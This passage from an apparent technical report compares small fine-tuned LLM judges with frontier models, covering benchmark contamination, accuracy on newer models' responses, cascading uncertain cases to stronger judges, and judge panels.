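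Correctness is an exception to this consensus. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which one was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which one had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time. Much of the disagreement between judges is therefore about facts, even in data about taste.

A small model that is good at checking answers isn't necessarily good at rating conversations. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4 was the best of 16 small models at deciding whether a solution was correct when given the answer key. But it came ninth at rating the quality of whole conversations, where its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two very large open models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, had the highest correlation, at 0.57. These correlations measure agreement with the large models rather than accuracy, but even the best small judge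 would be a poor substitute for the large models on that task.

### Have the judges already seen the tests?

All of these tests except the 300 new prompts are public, and a model trained on the test questions could score well without being a good judge. This can happen in several ways, some favouring the small judges and others the frontier models.

The most direct way for a judge's score to be inflated is for test pairs to end up in its training data. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the tests. That catches copies but can miss paraphrases, and it leaves in other pairs of the same type. FARE's training sources include the MATH dataset, which also supplies some of PPE Correctness and ProcessBench, and the ReClor logic problems, which ReasoningJudgeBench also uses. GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses as well as the responses in ReasoningJudgeBench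 and in the 350 JudgeBench pairs used to test FARE, so FARE may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's typical mistakes. These overlaps would make FARE look better than it is, and the true gap to GPT-5 would be larger than the published one.

A model can also learn the answers to a benchmark's questions without seeing the response pairs. JudgeBench has been public since October 2024, and its knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a popular exam-style test. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have seen those questions with their solutions. That would be a large advantage on correctness pairs, since judges of very different ability reach about 95% when they have the right answer. It could help GPT-5 at least as much as Qwen3.6-27B, because larger models usually memorise more of their training data.

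Qwen3.6-27B's results are what we would expect if this had happened. It scored 13 points higher than o3-mini on the knowledge questions and 14 points lower on the reasoning puzzles. But o3-mini was a small model that wasn't known for its general knowledge, so Qwen3.6-27B may just know more, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

A comparison of old and new tests gives a little more evidence. If the JudgeBench questions had leaked mainly into GPT-5's training data, its lead should shrink on a test with different questions. It doesn't. GPT-5 leads FARE-20B by 20.6 points on JudgeBench and 22.5 on the newer ReasoningJudgeBench. (That test also uses public questions, so the check is a weak one.)

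The Skywork reward model's scores are more suspicious. It gets the same score as DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar, from 2023, but its correlation on *IF-RewardBench*, from 2026, is less than half of DeepSeek's. It may have been trained on pairs from LLMBar or from the many later datasets that imitate LLMBar's method. However, such training alone wouldn't explain why it is only 4 to 5 points behind DeepSeek on the other two instruction-following tests, which are also newer.

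### Judge training or better base models?

Xu and colleagues tested both FARE-20B and its base model, gpt-oss-20B, so comparing the two measures what judge training contributed. The last column below shows how much of the base model's gap to GPT-5 disappeared after training.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 | 19% |
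| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 | 23% |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 18% |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 | 15% |
| VerifyBench, hard version | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 22% |
| ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 98% |
| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 | All of it |

Training FARE on 2.5 million examples closed about a fifth of the gap on correctness pairs. It closed nearly all of the gap on finding wrong steps and judging tool use, two unusual tasks that FARE was trained on directly. A general model like gpt-oss-20B may already have most of the ability those tasks need and lack only exposure to their format and standard. Comparing two solutions to a hard problem is different because the judge may be unable to solve the problem, and training it to judge won't necessarily teach it how.

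Newer base models have contributed more on correctness pairs. Qwen3-8B, with no judge training, beat the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge by 10.3 points on JudgeBench, 5.6 on PPE Correctness and 6.5 on RM-Bench. J1 started from the older Llama 3.1. In *SLMJury*, the best score for Qwen2.5-3B was 77.7%, while the slightly larger Qwen3-4B, released within a year of it, reached 87.8%.

On adversarial pairs, judge training has raised accuracy more than switching to a newer untuned model. The Skywork reward model that Wen and colleagues tested scored 88.1% on LLMBar, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built on, scored 43.9%. Not all of that 44-point difference is due to training, because the reward model scores each response separately and Llama compared them. Jeong and colleagues found that scoring responses separately raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 13 points on the same pairs, which would leave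 about 30 points for training. Going from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, both untuned, added 18 points.

Better training data may also have helped on correctness pairs. Skywork's 2024 reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, and the newer 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.4%. That 14-point gain is nearly three times FARE-20B's. If both versions have the same base model, the gain must come from the training, but Nandakishore's table doesn't specify the newer version's base model, and a newer base could account for some of the gain.

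Together AI, which sells fine-tuning and hosting, has reported that a tuned 120-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-5.2. This adds little to the case that small judges can match frontier models, because the company ran the test itself and the model is at least four times as large as any small judge. Even without judge training, gpt-oss-120B was already 6 points ahead of FARE-20B on JudgeBench.

The obvious next step is to train a judge from a base model as strong as Qwen3.6-27B, which none of these experiments did. The gain might be modest, since FARE-8B had mixed results against the released Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so a small judge that matched it would still need to be compared with the frontier models of late 2026.

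## Does a fine-tuned judge stay accurate on newer models and unseen questions?

A fine-tuned judge learns from existing models' responses, but people then use it on responses from later models. In a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues found that on maths problems, judges trained on weaker models' responses scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger models' responses. But their base models showed about the same drop before any judge training, so most of it probably reflects a harder test rather than outdated training. Questions the judges had not seen in training caused a clearer loss, of up to 10.2 points.

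### Separating new responses from new questions

Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a question from one distribution, $Q$, and two responses from another, $R$:

$$X = Q \times R \times R$$

This lets them change the responses while keeping the questions fixed, or the other way round.

The weak and strong responses came from nine open models, which answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, four of the models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the other five in 42% to 50%. Any cut-off between 26% and 42% would therefore give the same two groups. The weak group includes Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong group includes Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models split into the same groups on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions.

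The researchers then made correctness pairs, each with two responses from the same model. The weak and strong sets use the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in score between them. To measure the effect of new questions, the researchers tested each judge on fresh responses to questions from its training data and on responses to questions not in that data. Each test has 2,500 pairs, shown in both orders.

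Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. For maths, they trained each model with SFT, with DPO and with the two combined, using weak responses in one run and strong responses in another. This produced 18 judges, each trained on 70,000 pairs. They never trained a judge on responses from its own base model. For MMLU-Pro, they left out Llama and used 10,000 training pairs.

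### The measures and the maths results

Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses of type $t$ and tested on responses of type $e$. The two main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

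The first is the change in accuracy when an old judge evaluates stronger responses. The second is how much accuracy on those responses improves when the judge is trained on strong responses instead.

For example, Llama trained by DPO on weak responses scored 39.4% on weak responses and 33.9% on strong ones, so its FutureProof value is −5.5 points. The version trained on strong responses scored 40.9% on them, 7.0 points higher, so the RefreshAdvantage is 7.0 points. The table gives the scores of all 18 maths judges on unseen questions, in per cent.

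| Base model | Method | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
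| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones. Seven of the nine losses are larger than the 2.8 points or so that chance could easily produce with tests of this size. Training on strong responses helped every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and helped least with SFT alone. (In their text, Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to the 24-billion-parameter model trained by DPO. Their raw scores show that it belongs to Ministral 8B trained with both methods, and that the larger model gained 4.4 points with DPO.)

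The training method and the base model mattered more than the age of the data. On strong responses, a Llama judge trained on weak responses with both methods scored 14 points higher than one trained on strong responses with DPO alone. With both methods, the 24-billion-parameter judge trained on weak responses scored 4 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Ministral judge trained on strong ones.

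### Outdated training or a harder test?

Strong models' responses may be harder for any judge, so a negative FutureProof value doesn't show that a judge's training has gone out of date. Even before training, the base models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 points after training on weak responses.

Training on weak responses raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on weak responses and 19.3 points on strong ones, so almost all of the benefit carried over. In the Llama example, 3.0 points of the 5.5-point shortfall existed before training.

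One weakness of this check is that the untrained models scored no better than a judge could by guessing. Their lower scores on strong responses might therefore mean that they contradicted themselves more often, not that they missed more errors. Average accuracy would help settle this, but Singh and colleagues don't report it. A real drop would, however, fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that prompted judges miss more errors in stronger models' solutions.

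Training on strong responses, however, raised accuracy on strong responses by 4.1 points on average and lowered it on weak ones by 1.1. Eight of the nine judges trained this way did better on strong responses than on weak ones, whereas the untrained models did better on weak ones. An old judge may therefore lose little of what it learned but still be several points less accurate than a judge trained on current responses.

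On MMLU-Pro, the six judges trained on weak responses lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and their untrained base models lost 1.3 and 1.4. Training on strong responses added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that changes in responses matter less for knowledge questions than for maths. The smaller training set could also explain why the losses were small, since these judges had learned less from it.

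These results don't show whether the gap to frontier models grows as a fine-tuned judge gets older. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher but didn't test it or any other frontier model as a judge. If a frontier judge also lost 4 points on strong responses, the gap would stay the same. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank on stronger models' solutions, but neither judge was fine-tuned.

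### Older responses and continued training

A developer who replaces an old judge may still need to evaluate older models, and the new judge loses little accuracy on their responses. On weak maths responses, new judges (trained on strong responses) scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than old judges (trained on weak ones). All three new SFT judges were less accurate than the old ones, while the results for the other methods were mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the new judges were about as good as the old ones or slightly better.

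Singh and colleagues also tried updating existing judges instead of training new ones. They took the DPO judges trained on weak maths responses and trained them further on strong responses, for about a third as long as a new judge would need. These are the results on strong responses to unseen questions, in per cent.

| Base model | Weak responses only | Weak, then strong | Strong responses only |
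|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears, but in their own results the judges trained from scratch are still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. The mistake seems to come from the RefreshAdvantage figures for the updated judges, which are close to zero for Ministral and Mistral. Those figures compare the updated judge with the old one, so a value near zero means that the update barely improved the judge.

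The updated judges' FutureProof values moved closer to zero, as the paper reports, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mostly because accuracy on weak responses fell, by 1.1 and 1.7 points respectively. With a different DPO setting, the update made both judges less accurate on strong responses.

Continued training might work better if it lasted longer or mixed old and new responses. FARE's developers used responses from 12 models at once, but Singh and colleagues didn't train a judge on a mixture.

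### Unseen questions

Of the 18 maths judges, 17 were less accurate on new questions. The exception, a Ministral judge trained by SFT, gained 0.6 points. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on strong responses with both methods lost the most, falling from 81.3% on questions from its training data to 71.1% on new ones. On MMLU-Pro, the losses were about 1 to 4.5 points.

Here the untrained models' scores support Singh and colleagues' interpretation. Their maths scores on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.3 points on average, compared with 4.9 points for the trained judges, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably memorised some of the answers. During training they saw labelled right and wrong responses to the same question, and recognising the right final answer makes judging much easier. Similarly, continued training raised the updated judges'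 accuracy on strong responses by 2.5 to 3.3 points on familiar questions, but only Llama gained more than a point on new ones.

Most of what the judges learned carried over to new questions. Before training, the 24-billion-parameter model scored about 38% on both new and familiar questions. Training raised its score by 33 points on the new questions and 44 on the familiar ones. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data will therefore overestimate its accuracy on other questions. But someone who repeatedly judges answers to the same questions, such as those in a fixed benchmark, could benefit from training a judge on them.

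The unseen questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so this is still an in-domain test. Singh and colleagues don't report how the maths judges did on MMLU-Pro, or how the MMLU-Pro judges did on maths. Accuracy could fall further in a new subject, and early fine-tuned judges did much worse when the task format changed.

### Responses from much stronger models

The "strong" models in this study are weak by current standards. The best of them solved half the maths problems, and none was a reasoning model. Strength is also only a rough proxy for age, since Ministral 8B, in the weak group, came out a month after the two Qwen2.5 models in the strong group. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the study or repeated it with newer models.

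*Hard2Verify* tests judges on solutions from more capable models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 80 recent olympiad problems, and experts marked every step of the 200 solutions used. One task is to find the first wrong step, as in the older ProcessBench. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In the next table, the ProcessBench scores of GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B come from the FARE paper, which ran both models with less reasoning effort.

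| Judge | Type | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Reward model for single steps | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Prompted | 73.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The Qwen reward model, which is too large to count as a small judge, was 6 points behind GPT-5 on ProcessBench and 32 behind on *Hard2Verify*. This looks like the widening gap that Singh and colleagues couldn't measure, but the questions changed along with the responses. Most of the new questions are open-ended, and many require a proof. Such reward models learn whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which is a looser standard than a proof requires. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no judge training, fell even further and was one of several weaker judges that accepted almost every step.

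gpt-oss-20B did much better when it only had to decide whether a whole solution was sound. Its accuracy, averaged over sound and flawed solutions, was 83.9%, compared with 89.7% for GPT-5 and 66.8% for the Qwen reward model. A small general model that reasons at length can therefore judge frontier models' solutions more accurately than a larger model trained to judge those of older models.

More recent results also favour small prompted judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs written by language models and graded by people. Qwen3.5-35B, which is slightly larger than a small judge, was right 76.6% of the time by the same averaged measure, compared with 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, sometimes after silently filling in a missing argument.

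Naik and colleagues then collected 12 verdicts per proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight verdicts favoured it. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. They had tuned the prompts on gpt-oss-120B, so the method worked on a different judge without any training.

Prompted judges can also have trouble with new kinds of model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges' comparisons of correct solutions to predict how well new models would do on harder problems. Predictions based on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In four of ten half-year periods in maths and science, the method was no better than assuming that new models were as capable as the previous ones on average. However, predicting ability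 is a different task from choosing the better response, and the errors may come from the older models used for calibration rather than from the judge.

### Keeping a judge up to date

For reward models, there is further evidence that new responses are worth more than extra training on old ones. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, a 2026 study of reward-model training (*The Flip Side of RLHF*, 2026),

 a reward model with 3 billion parameters improved on six benchmarks when it learned from the current responses of the chatbot it was helping to train. More passes over a fixed set of older preferences added little.

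When the judge changes, scores from the old and new versions may not be comparable, so an apparent improvement in a chatbot can come from the change of judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) scored the same responses with successive judges. Moving from a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion gave a reliable gain, but further steps up to 32 billion did not, and neither did moving between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models.

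No one yet knows how often a judge needs retraining in practice. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge for a recommendation service, with monitoring that triggers retraining when the judge's accuracy drifts. The experiments lasted only months, and the monitoring had not yet triggered retraining in live use.

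## When can a small judge replace a frontier model, and when should it hand the case over?

A small judge can replace a frontier model on cases where it is about as accurate, and should hand the rest over. The difficulty is identifying those cases without knowing the right verdicts. Most schemes use the small judge's own confidence, which works fairly well on ordinary pairs. But on adversarial pairs, small judges are often just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

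### CascadedEval

Huang and colleagues found that four early fine-tuned judges failed on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. To keep using such judges, they proposed CascadedEval, in which the fine-tuned judge evaluates every pair and GPT-4 then re-evaluates the half on which the judge was least confident.

The confidence measure uses the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible next token as it writes its evaluation:

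$$SE = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the evaluation, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. This is the average entropy of the judge's choices. A step where two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5% contributes 0.20, and an even split between them contributes 0.69.

A low value therefore means the judge is confident. But the paper counts the higher-scoring half of each test as the confident half, and the judge is more accurate on that half, so the experiments must have used the opposite sign. Someone who used the printed formula and kept the high-scoring pairs would keep the half where the judge is less confident.

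The calibrated version subtracts the entropy of the base model on the same text:

$$SE_{\text{cal}} = SE_{\text{judge}} - SE_{\text{base}}$$

With the sign as printed, a strongly negative value of the calibrated measure means that training made the judge much more certain than its base model was. The measure is meant to count only the confidence that comes from judge training, but it performed almost the same as plain entropy. Averaged over four tests, JudgeLM-7B was 79.6% accurate on the half of cases it was surest of by plain entropy, 79.1% on the half it was surest of by the calibrated measure, and 68.4% on a random half.

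The next table shows the accuracy of the whole scheme in per cent. The third column gives the expected accuracy if the scheme sent GPT-4 a random half of the pairs.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | Random half to GPT-4 | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| JudgeLM's | 82.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM's | 68.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J's | 45.3 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
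| Average | 69.7 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

CascadedEval raised the average by 7.8 points. Handing any half of the pairs to the frontier model would have added 4.6 of those points, and choosing the half by confidence added the other 3.2.

The SALAD-Bench result can't be quite right. JudgeLM was 91.6% accurate on the half of the cases it judged itself, so even if GPT-4 judged the other half perfectly, the combined accuracy would be 95.8%, not the reported 96.4%. The mismatch is larger for Auto-J, where the paper reports 93.9% but the maximum possible is 91.0%. Excluding SALAD-Bench, JudgeLM's average still rises from 65.3% to 71.2%, compared with 72.3% for GPT-4, so the main conclusion holds.

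### When passing cases on works

Let $k$ be the share of pairs the small judge keeps, $a_{\text{kept}}$ its accuracy on them, and $f_{\text{passed}}$ the frontier model's accuracy on the pairs it receives. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,f_{\text{passed}}$$

If the frontier model judged everything, the second term would be the same, and the first would use its own accuracy on the kept pairs, $f_{\text{kept}}$. The accuracy lost by using the small judge is therefore

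$$\text{loss} = k\,(f_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{kept}})$$

The small judge's mistakes on pairs it hands to the frontier model don't affect the final verdicts. A small judge with mediocre overall accuracy can therefore be good enough if it matches the frontier model on the pairs it keeps.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ordinary pairs to judge. Running the small judge on all of them costs $0.50. Running the frontier model on all of them would cost $12, which is about what *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6. The small judge decides 600 pairs and gets 552 right (92%). The other 400 go to the frontier model, which gets 320 right (80%). Together they get 872 right, for $0.50 + 0.4 × $12 = $5.30. If the frontier model would have got 558 of the small judge's 600 pairs right, using it for everything would have given 878 correct verdicts. In that case, using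 both models saves the developer more than half the money but gives 6 fewer correct verdicts.

If the pairs are adversarial but the small judge's confidence doesn't drop, it still keeps 600 of them. The next table shows two such cases.

| 1,000 pairs, 600 kept | Small judge on kept pairs | Frontier model on all pairs | Combined accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 0.6 |
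| Adversarial, recent small judge | 65% | 88% | 74.2% | 13.8 |
| Adversarial, early judge with GPT-4 | 30% | 73% | 47.2% | 25.8 |

The 65% is about what the 8-billion-parameter judge in *VERA* (2026), a recent method for training judges, scored on LLMBar's adversarial subsets. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 70%. The table is based on the assumption that a judge's confidence does not predict its accuracy on adversarial pairs, so the judge is no more accurate on the pairs it keeps than on the pairs it hands over.

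The developer wouldn't see this failure in the bill, because the small judge hands the same number of pairs to the frontier model in every row. The developer could also miss it in the overall accuracy. If one pair in ten were adversarial, a loss of 13.8 points on those pairs would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

### Is a small judge less confident on adversarial pairs?

Huang and colleagues didn't test CascadedEval on LLMBar. In the most direct later test, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026) ran five open models as judges on all 419 LLMBar pairs. The majority vote was wrong 37.1% of the time.

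They then measured how well various signals separated the right votes from the wrong ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong vote looks riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 means the signal is useless. The judges' average confidence scored 0.498. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the highest confidence left an error rate of 38.1%, no better than keeping them all. On the other four benchmarks in the paper, the same signal scored between 0.60 and 0.72.

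These figures include LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, so confidence might be an even worse signal on the adversarial pairs alone. Each of the five trials used only 83 test pairs, but the results still make it unlikely that confidence is a good signal.

Disagreement between the judges was somewhat more informative, with an AUROC of 0.585. The best signal, at 0.654, was a combined score that also included whether verdicts changed with response order or instruction wording. Among the half of pairs with the safest scores, the vote was still wrong 23.8% of the time. The score also required 30 judgements per pair, because each of the five judges saw the pair under six conditions.

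Li and colleagues got better results with JEV, a cheap hosted judge that outputs a probability for each verdict and no text. JEV's size isn't public, so it may not count as a small judge here. Its confidence was less reliable on misleading pairs but still useful. On RM-Bench, its AUROC was 0.84 when the two responses had the same style and 0.76 when the worse one was more elaborate. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when style favoured the better response and 7.9% when it favoured the worse one. JEV matched GPT-6 on LLMBar's natural pairs but trailed it by 18 points on the adversarial Neighbor pairs.

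On correctness pairs, handing cases over worked well but saved less. JEV was 12 points behind GPT-6 on JudgeBench, and handing over 65% of the pairs closed 94% of that gap. In a live test on 570 new correctness pairs, the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone, but it saved only a quarter of the fee because JEV handed over 74% of the pairs. A judge's confidence often falls when it can't solve a problem, so it hands over more cases and costs rise before accuracy drops. A polished wrong answer is more dangerous because it can leave the judge's confidence high.

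Over 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the combination of JEV and GPT-6 beat GPT-6 alone by 0.9 points at 41% of the cost. JEV handed only 31% of the pairs to GPT-6, but these presumably needed longer reasoning, so they cost more than average. The researchers tried seven other cheap or open-weight judges in JEV's place. None stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each.

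Passing a case on also doesn't help if the frontier model can't judge it either. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, yet both averaged more than 90% confidence.

The choice of confidence measure also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to choose which prompts to send to a stronger evaluator. Using the margin between the judge's scores captured 5% of the best possible gain, while prompting the judge for a confidence interval captured 26%. For reward models, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) reports that sending uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 worked better than sending random ones.

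### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

CascadedEval passes on a fixed half of the pairs, whether or not the judge is reliable on the half it keeps. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead let the user set a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and choose a confidence threshold that meets it. If $c(x)$ is the judge's confidence on pair $x$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the guarantee is

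$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

For a target of 85%, $\alpha$ is 0.15. The guarantee can fail if the pairs used to set the threshold happen to be unusually easy, but the probability of failure is at most $\delta$, which the researchers set to 10%.

The method needs a few hundred pairs that people have already labelled. It starts with a very high threshold, counts the judge's disagreements with people above it, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds $\alpha$. Using the bound protects against disagreement rates that look low by chance in small samples. If the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 kept pairs, the observed rate is 5% and the 90% upper bound is about 7.6%. With 1 disagreement in 20, the observed rate is the same, but the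 bound is about 18%.

Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and pairs on which no judge meets its threshold get no verdict. On chat responses from Chatbot Arena, a sequence of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The two cheaper models gave more than four fifths of the verdicts, but 37% of the pairs got no verdict.

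Mistral's raw probabilities predicted its errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.457 on one dataset, slightly worse than chance. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with a different set of labelled examples to imitate a different annotator, and averaged the probabilities. This raised Mistral's AUROC to 0.632 but also raised the cost. The paper's 40% saving is relative to prompting GPT-4 five times per pair. The five-prompt version cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 verdict, and a one-prompt version cost about a third less than that single verdict.

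The guarantee holds only if the new pairs resemble the labelled ones. In one test, the new responses came from models not in the labelled set, and the method still met its target in at least 90% of runs. Nobody seems to have tested it on pairs built to mislead the judge. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all kept pairs, so a judge could meet an 85% target while getting most of a rare adversarial type wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains, but its guarantee depends on the same assumption about the labelled data.

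### Panels of small judges

In *SLMJury*, where the judges had an answer key, voting among several small judges barely improved on using the best one alone. The best three-judge vote scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes, so voting could not correct them. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

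Judges can share a mistake even when one of them is confident in it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 cases in which JEV rated an essay wrongly on a criterion with about 90% confidence or more. Three other low-priced judges gave the same wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 18 expected if their errors were independent.

Bi and colleagues had more success with debate. Their panels consist of several copies of one model, each prompted to reason in a different style. The copies decide whether an answer is correct, criticise each other's reasoning, revise their verdicts and vote. The next table shows percentage accuracy on three kinds of maths problem.

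| Judge | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 66.8 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-14B panel | 77.9 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B alone | 77.9 | 90.8 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B alone | 67.4 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B panel | 70.0 | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| Phi-4 alone | 67.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Phi-4 panel | 64.2 | 66.9 | 72.8 |

Qwen's gains are large, mostly because debate made it accept fewer wrong answers. In number theory, one copy caught 37% of the wrong answers and the panel caught 87%. But for the other two models, the panel did worse than the single judge in four of the six comparisons. The Qwen panel slightly outperformed the larger model, but that model has 30 billion parameters, so it would count as a small judge in this report, and it judged without debate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a panel can match a frontier model.

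On adversarial pairs, a panel of judges may be more useful for deciding which cases to hand over than for judging them. When Ba and colleagues tested five judges on LLMBar, the panel's vote was wrong more than a third of the time, but disagreement among the judges still predicted errors better than their confidence did.

### Does test accuracy predict usefulness?

A judge that scores well on a benchmark can still be a poor choice for labelling training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for producing preference data, which developers can use to train a chatbot. The system collects responses to each prompt from 30 open models, selects two and has a large prompted judge label the better one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the prompted judge on RewardBench 2, but models trained on labels made from its scores were worse than those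 trained on the prompted judge's labels.

One possible reason is that a benchmark counts every mistake equally, while consistent mistakes do more harm in training than random ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if a judge's mistakes all favour longer answers, the chatbot learns to write longer answers. A judge that is right 88% of the time but has a consistent bias could therefore do more harm than an unbiased one that is right 85% of the time. Another possibility is that the reward model does better on the kinds of response in RewardBench 2 than on those from the 30 models.

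A judge can also be accurate enough and still not save money. In June 2026, one researcher gave a specialist judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on 413 scored transcripts, to AI agents that audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. On new transcripts, the judge could tell fairly well whether a hidden behaviour had appeared (AUROC 0.77). The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, used it in every audit.

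When the prompt required agents to use the judge early, their success rate rose from 48% to 60% in a small first trial, but the improvement disappeared in a larger sample. The judge clearly helped agents find one behaviour from its training data that they had usually missed. It made them worse at finding another behaviour from its training data that they had usually found without help. It made no significant difference for two behaviours that were not in its training data.

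The agents mostly used the judge to confirm what they already suspected. When they were free to choose, 98% of the time they called it to score a response they had just obtained to test their own theory. Claude accounted for 97% to 99% of the cost, and the judge didn't reduce the number of steps Claude took. Requiring the agents to use the judge raised the cost by about 17%. CascadedEval saves money because it doesn't send GPT-4 the cases its small judge handles, but here the judge didn't replace any of Claude's work.

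### How to check a small judge before using it

A developer can find out most of what matters with a few hundred labelled pairs:

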